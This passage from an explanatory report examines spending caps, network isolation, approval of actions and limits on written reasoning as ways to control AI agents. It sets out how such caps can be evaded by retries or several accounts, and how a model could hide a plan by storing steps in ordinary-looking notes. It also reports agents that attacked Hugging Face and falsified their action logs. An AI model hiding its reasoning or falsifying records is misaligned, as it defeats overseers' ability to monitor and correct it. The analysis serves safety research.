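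It is still small compared with what people spend on legitimate work. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, about 14 times as much. In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a program, close to the median time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in. A $40 cap would probably have stopped most or all of the break-ins, but it would also have stopped the MirrorCode job. A fixed dollar cap also allows more AI use each year as prices fall.

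A cap per run is weaker still if the user can start again. About half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost no more than the median of $168, so a cap at that amount would have left a success rate of about 50%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 75% with two attempts and 94% with four. It could be higher if each agent saved notes for the next. A spending cap would therefore have to cover all of a user's runs, and even then a determined attacker could get around it by opening several accounts.

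The same budget can also be safe for one model and dangerous for another. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, so stopping it did not require a small budget. A cap based on an old model's failures needs to be tested again when a new model arrives.

Limits on access separate harmful work from useful work better than limits on money do. An agent with no connection to a company's network can't attack that network directly, however much money it has, and some valuable work needs no connection. For example, the session in which Claude found the faster 3SUM algorithm could have run on an isolated computer. Isolation would make an agent useless for booking travel or maintaining a live website, though. It also doesn't prevent people from doing harm with the system's answers, such as instructions for a weapon.

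For work that does need access, a developer can require approval for risky actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person spends one minute checking each, the review takes almost 17 hours, longer than the median break-in. People can therefore check only some of the actions, and a program or another model has to choose which ones. How well the cap works then depends on how well that program or model chooses.

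### Reasoning as a resource

Limiting how much a language model can write also limits how long it can reason. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, passing information through a fixed number of layers. To work through a longer chain of steps, it normally writes down intermediate results and reads them again. Developers can inspect this written reasoning, so a model that needs it to make long plans can't easily make them in secret.

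In December 2025, Greenblatt tested how well models could answer mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning, and compared their success with how long the problems would take people. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning it was expected to solve half of the problems that would take a person that long. The horizon of the best models had been doubling about every nine months. With reasoning and tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's tasks, about 90 times as long. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different kinds of tasks and Greenblatt used a model's estimates of the human times instead of timing people.

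At that rate of doubling, the horizon would reach about 9 minutes by the end of 2026, an hour in late 2028, and a working day in early 2031. If it doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's horizons for models that can reason in writing, it would reach an hour in early 2027.

A secret plan would probably need a much higher success rate than 50%. With the S-shaped curve that METR uses and an illustrative steepness of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes has a 90% horizon of 23 seconds. A plan that depends on ten pieces of hidden reasoning, each with a 90% chance of success, works 35% of the time.

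These numbers are not a firm limit on hidden planning. Greenblatt measured mathematics, and a model may be better or worse at planning how to deceive someone. He also found that repeating the question in the prompt improved some models' answers, even though they still wrote no reasoning. The extra text gave them more computation, so forbidding written reasoning doesn't fully cap how much a model can think. A model could also spread a plan over many steps and store intermediate results in ordinary-looking notes or code. Each step could then fit within the short horizon while the whole plan took much longer.

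Pretraining seems to determine much of a model's ability to reason without writing. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A cap on the tokens a finished model may write would therefore leave much of the ability intact, and could make oversight harder if it removed the written reasoning developers use to see what the model is doing. A cap on pretraining compute would restrict the ability more directly, although better pretraining methods could raise it again without extra compute.

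Written reasoning also helps only if someone reads it in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified entries. But the agents often described their intentions openly and did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. The attack still went on for days. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that took time to catch. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, enough to pay for about 2,400 break-ins at the median cost in AISI's test.
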